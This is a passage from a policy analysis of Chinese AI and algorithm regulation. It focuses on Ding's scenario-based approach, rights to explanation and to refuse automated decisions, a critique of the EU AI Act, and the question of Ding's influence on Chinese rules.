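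This would make scenario-based explanation more predictable. A bank could prepare for the questions, because they stay the same even though the answers vary. But the test is a proposal in a journal, and no reported judgment seems to have settled how much a company must disclose under Article 24. The part on liability may also disappoint claimants, because a person who received a poor explanation would have trouble proving a loss. A better explanation might only have confirmed that the bank was entitled to refuse. An order to explain properly would often help claimants more than damages.

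Technical standards may fill part of the gap. In 2021 the People's Bank of China issued specifications for evaluating the security, explainability and accuracy of financial algorithms, and a recommended national standard from 2025 covers automated decisions based on personal information. Judges can use such standards as a guide to good practice, but they are not binding, as Wang Menglu points out about the earlier ones.

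The same paragraph also lets people respond to a bad decision by refusing fully automated treatment. Wang Yuan (2022), in *The Legitimacy and Realization of Right to Refusing Solely Automated Decision-making*, compares this with the European rule, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions but allows exceptions. Wang reads the EU's principle of keeping a "human in the loop" as a duty on the company rather than a right of the individual. China reaches a similar result less directly, because the individual has to demand it. Wang defends this approach as protecting people without unreasonably obstructing the AI industry.

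The right applies only when a decision comes solely from an automated system and has a major effect on the person. Wang sees the right as a way for individuals, together with their other rights, to take part before, during and after the decision, rather than as a remedy after the event. This helps with the timing problem in Article 24, because a person who may refuse in advance must have some information in advance.

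By Ding's own argument, a right to refuse automated decisions protects fewer people than a duty to provide human review. The duty requires a company to provide a human reviewer even for people who know nothing about the law, while the right benefits only those who object, who are likely to be better informed. A company can also appoint an employee who approves whatever the program recommends, and then argue that its decisions are no longer fully automated.

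The problem is greater when a public authority makes the decision, because people usually cannot turn to a different one. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* ("Justifying and applying the right to refuse automated decisions in intelligent administration"), published in 2025, calls the clause fairly crude and proposes a middle course between an outright ban and a purely individual right. It would extend the right to more kinds of official decision and define "major effect" more clearly.

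### Can companies get away with saying little?

A company allowed to adapt its explanation to the circumstances may well do so to its own advantage. The bank knows its model and the applicant doesn't, so the bank is better placed to argue that a short answer was reasonable. Even a detailed answer may mislead. Engineers usually explain a complicated model's decision afterwards, using a separate method, and different methods can give different reasons for the same decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* warns against relying on such explanations where the company and the person have opposing interests, because the company can pick a method that makes the decision look good.

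Ding still has a strong argument against a uniform demand for detail. If every company had to give the fullest possible account, many would send long documents that protect them in court and help nobody, as happened with privacy notices. The problems he found with disclosure, including trade secrets and gaming, would also return. The European court's ruling supports him here, because it rejected a bare formula and judged an explanation by whether the recipient could use it.

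But those reasons count only against a high fixed standard, not a low one. American credit law shows that a minimum can be quite simple. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the United States, which has no general right to an explanation, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give those reasons. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remained. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions in more than one industry.

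The American credit rule is scenario-based in Ding's sense, since it applies to one field and one kind of decision, but it leaves a lender little room to claim that it was appropriate to give no reasons. A Chinese regulator could write similar minimum rules for loans, hiring and the suspension of accounts, and let everything above the minimum vary. The stallholder sees only her own letter, but the regulator could also check explanations against internal records, because the PIPL already requires companies to assess the impact of automated decision-making in advance and to keep the assessment for at least three years. If a bank's assessment listed home address as an important factor but its letters to refused applicants never mentioned it, the regulator would know to ask about the omission.

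## Ding's proposal for AI law and his influence on Chinese rules

Ding has a first degree in electronic and communications engineering and law doctorates from Peking University and Yale, according to the biographical note in his Chinese translation of the EU's AI Act. He translated the full Act in 2024 and argued the same year that China should not copy it. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk"), Ding (2024) traces the Act's problems to one cause, its attempt to regulate every AI risk in a unified way.

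### The case against the EU design

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places many duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems, including chatbots, face only transparency duties, and the rest face almost none. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because it is meant for use in a listed field, such as hiring or credit. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

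Ding finds this classification reasonable up to a point, but sees a tension between product risks and risks to fundamental rights. Comparing lifts with hiring software may illustrate his concern. An engineer can test a lift's control software before anyone buys the lift. Whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly depends on the employer, the job and the applicants, which the developer knows little about. Yet both systems need much the same risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

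He also calls the grading unscientific and rigid. For example, the Act in principle treats software that evaluates students' learning as high-risk, whether it marks a weekly quiz or a final exam. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, so the grading is less rigid than it first looks. Ding's complaint about large models is easier to defend. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that does not depend on how people use the model.

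Ding still overstates how uniform the Act is. Its high-risk fields are themselves settings, and his own test of user, affected person and field would pick out many of them. The remaining dispute is whether all these settings should carry the same duties, and whether most of those duties should fall on the company that develops the system.

### Duties for users, self-regulation for providers

Ding wants China to supervise AI risk by industry, sector and existing legal relationship. The duties would apply to organisations that use AI, or to the products that contain it. Providers of AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except on matters such as national security and major public safety. He would treat public authorities and companies differently, and rely on tort law to deal with companies after harm has occurred.

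If a hospital, a bank and a welfare office all used the same language model, Ding's scheme would have health regulators supervise the hospital and financial regulators supervise the bank, while the welfare office would answer for its decisions under public law. The company that built the model would have few duties in advance. This approach makes good use of existing law. Doctors owe their patients a standard of care whether or not they use AI, and a health regulator knows far more about diagnosis than a general AI regulator would.

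The scheme is weaker when the fault lies in the model. If a model confuses milligrams with micrograms, every hospital that uses it will get the same error, and none of them can retrain it. A large hospital might insist on guarantees from the developer, but a village clinic could not. Zheng Zhifeng (2025), in *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* ("The legislative position of AI users and their regulation in three dimensions"), also puts users at the centre of a future law, but would give them rights to information and control in return for duties to use AI reasonably and manage its risks. A right to information would at least let the clinic ask what the developer had tested.

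Ding's reliance on tort law is also in tension with his 2018 complaint that tort law works poorly when information passes through many hands, because AI products also pass through many hands. He could reply that his scheme gives the victim an obvious defendant, the hospital, which can then pursue the developer. But the patient must still prove that the software caused the injury. And if a shopping site overcharges each customer by a few yuan, hardly anyone will sue.

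The exception for national security is a further difficulty because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, interprets the term broadly. In *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* (2022), a commentary on the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, the CAC justifies extra duties on services that can influence public opinion by saying that such services involve national security risks. On that reading, the provider of any popular chatbot would fall under Ding's exception, and self-regulation would apply mainly to little-known providers.

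### Rival plans

Other Chinese scholars share Ding's doubts about copying Europe but draw different conclusions. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), proposes a "general principles" statute, similar to the general part of a civil code. It would aim to promote development, and legislators would complete the system gradually. Zhang's proposal is compatible with much of what Ding wants, since a short general statute can leave regulators to write the rules for each setting.

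Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), agrees that risks are hard to assess and classify, and adds that managing risk means letting some damage happen. Lin proposes that the law create new rights, worded abstractly enough that their meaning can change with the setting. Regulators would also run sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, and adjust the rules as they learn. Ding would probably prefer the sandboxes to the rights, because he thinks people find rights over data hard to use. But Lin's rights would cover harms that no sector regulator had foreseen, whereas Ding's scheme would leave the victims to rely on tort law.

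In 2020 Zhou Hanhua wanted a general public-law right of control over personal information, but he prefers flexibility for AI. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("The positioning of China's AI legislation"), Zhou (2024) objects that officials have treated AI partly as a branch of online content management, which he thinks is a poor fit for a new technology. He wants legislators to take small, quick steps, amend existing laws field by field and repeal rules that hold AI back. He warns that a "one-size-fits-all" law could do damage that is hard to reverse. His plan is the closest of the three to Ding's, but Zhou is mainly concerned with industrial development and Ding with matching duties to risks.

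Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose and rules of AI legislation around trustworthiness"), gives the best reason to still want a single statute, which is that rules written one technology at a time overlap and define the same terms differently. Wang would first sort AI into high, medium and low risk, then vary the duties within each level according to where the AI is used. Medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing would both be high-risk, for example, but the rules for diagnosis would stress data security and explainable results, while those for sentencing would stress fairness and tracing responsibility. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: European experience and the Chinese path"), similarly combine general and specific provisions with regulation that changes by scenario.

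This mixture seems better than a purely scenario-based law. A company with a new kind of product could look up the duties for its risk level, even if nobody had written rules for its setting. But Wang's proposal still has the problem Ding identified in Europe, since somebody has to assign the levels.

Ding's 2024 article offers principles for legislators, whereas some of his colleagues have written whole bills. One group released the first version of its AI Model Law in August 2023 and, according to Legal Daily, the third in March 2025.

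### What varies in the 2022 algorithm rules

The CAC and three other agencies signed the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions on 31 December 2021. Some clauses apply to every recommendation service, and others depend on what the service does or whom it affects.

| Rule | Services covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and control of user labels | All | Let users refuse personalised recommendations |
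| Ethics (Articles 4, 7 and 8) | All | Review the ethics of the technology; do not induce addiction or excessive spending |
| News (Article 13) | News services | Hold a licence; do not generate fake news |
| Minors and the elderly (Articles 18 and 19) | Services to these groups | Adapt the service and protect them from particular harms |
| Work dispatch (Article 20) | Platforms that assign work | Protect pay and rest; improve the algorithms for orders and hours |
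| Pricing (Article 21) | Sales to consumers | Do not set unreasonably different prices |
| Registration | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | File details and a self-assessment within ten working days |

The clauses on minors, workers and consumers follow the pattern Ding recommends, because the duty depends on the person affected and the field. The CAC's commentary similarly defends them as a way to avoid coarse "one-size-fits-all" legislation. But the off-switch requirement is the same for a video app and a map. Registration falls somewhere in between, because a service's influence on the public determines whether it must register, but the basic requirements after that are uniform. The first filings, published in August 2022, included both search-engine filters and apps that recommend parenting tips, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*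 (2024), a history from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

A rule for one setting can still be vague. Article 20, for example, requires platforms to protect delivery workers' rights but sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day. Even so, an engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan's public filing described a system that produces four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. It is unclear how much this helped riders, and the public outcry of 2020 may have influenced the companies as much as the rule did.

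The Chinese rules depart furthest from Ding's approach in how they treat the state, which he wants the law to handle separately from companies. The PIPL binds state bodies, but the algorithm registry covers private-sector services. New York City, by contrast, has a directory of the algorithms its own agencies use. Sheehan concludes that Chinese rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies, but not the same protection from the party-state.

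### Generative AI and the statute still to come

Later rules continued to target particular uses of AI, but imposed more duties on providers than Ding would. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-edited media, cover companies that supply the underlying technology as well as those that run the service. The suppliers must also carry out security assessments and register.

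The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which fits Ding's view that how a model is used matters more than the model itself. But they treat a company that supplies its model through a programming interface as a provider, and make providers responsible for the content their systems generate and for the lawfulness of their training data. A company that supplies a model to a hospital in this way could therefore have duties that Ding would leave to self-regulation. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, views the Measures more favourably, as focusing on services and leaving room for technical development at the model level.

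In practice, regulators have looked at the models too. According to Sheehan, they began withholding registration until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made the filing system work more like licensing. A draft standard of October 2023 required that objectionable content make up less than 4% of each training dataset and that more than 90% of answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. Much of the content it restricts is political. Ding might accept some of these restrictions on national security grounds, but the same percentages would apply to a homework helper and a travel assistant.

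The 2025 labelling rules are more uniform still, since they require a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files, whatever their purpose. This is a sensible exception to regulation by scenario, because a fake photograph shared as a joke between friends can reach a news site within minutes, and a label that depended on the original setting would be little use by then.

The 2026 Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI, such as virtual companions, come closest to what Ding recommends because they deal with one kind of use and the emotional dependence it can cause. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI and must give more protection to vulnerable groups. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI services"), criticise the rules for having only one criterion for vulnerability. They would also consider a user's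 mental state, which seems right, because a lonely, depressed thirty-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful seventy-year-old. Even a rule for a single setting therefore has to decide how finely to classify users. Dong and Wang also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

China has no national AI statute yet. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The National People's Congress Standing Committee's annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. It includes the "healthy development" of AI among the preparatory projects, which the relevant bodies are to research and draft, with review to follow if circumstances allow.

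The State Council's plan for 2026 sounds more urgent. Legal Daily (2026), in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), quotes its call to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules for shared elements such as data and algorithms and for "key application scenarios". This combines a general law with rules for particular settings, but it is unclear from the quoted passage whether the general law would grade risks as the EU does. On 4 November, Caixin (2026), in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation"), reported that China still had no unified national AI law.

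Cities and provinces are meanwhile writing their own rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, presents these rules as a way to test ideas for national regulation. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this order in his interview with Legal Daily, arguing that China should regulate separate fields first and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. AI is used in such varied settings, he thinks, that an early general law might contain only empty principles.

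### Looking for Ding's influence

Much of this resembles what Ding proposed, but little evidence connects it to him. No record has surfaced that he drafted or advised on a rule, which would be the strongest evidence. His article with Wang Liming on the PIPL doesn't show that he influenced the law, because it was published almost three months after the legislature adopted the law and praises the finished text. The 2024 article received money from a major project of the Ministry of Science and Technology, but state funding is common for Chinese academics and doesn't show that any official acted on his research.

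The absence of a record does not prove that Ding had no role. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it, and it does not always publish their names. Ding could have been one of those experts, but so could many other people.

Sheehan never mentions Ding, and he finds other origins for several important clauses. Advisers who worked on the algorithm rules told him that the 2020 magazine article about delivery riders had prompted the protection for workers. The clause on monopolies probably came from the market regulator, which signed the final version but not the draft. He offers two possible sources for the registry. One is Liu Deliang, a legal scholar who called for a registry in 2016 after a student died following a treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. The other is the New York directory,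 which an expert mentioned during the CAC's consultations.

The dates also weaken the case for giving Ding much credit for the general idea. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, and the committee drew up technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and in finance. Ding's article on algorithms came out in December 2020. His earlier writing on context in personal information may have influenced people before then, but regulators had practical reasons to proceed by sector even if they hadn't read him.

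The CAC's commentary rejects uniform rules, but this does not show that Ding influenced it. CSIS, which published the translation, credits the commentary to the CAC and names no individual author, and the text does not mention Ding. The commentary attributes its principle of "hierarchical and classified" governance to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The phrase "one-size-fits-all" is not evidence of Ding's influence either, because Zhou Hanhua also uses it.

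Courts provide a slightly closer match. The Hangzhou Internet Court and China University of Political Science and Law (2024) recommend "scenario-based governance" in *算法技术的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of algorithm technology"), a study for a Supreme People's Court research project. The term is almost identical to Ding's, but the abstract doesn't credit him, and the study is not a court ruling. Chinese officials and companies also routinely use 场景 ("scenario") for any practical use of a technology, as in the State Council's "key application scenarios".

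One of Ding's 2018 proposals did become law: Article 70 of the PIPL lets prosecutors bring public-interest lawsuits over personal information. On 6 November 2026 the legislature adopted a law devoted to public-interest suits by prosecutors (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). But prosecutors had gained the power to bring such suits in other fields in 2017, a year before Ding's article, so extending it to personal information was an obvious next step.

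Ding's influence on other scholars is much easier to document. Wang Yi, for example, argues that a future AI law should adjust its requirements to each setting, and cites Ding's 2020 article in a footnote on why scenario-based regulation is necessary.
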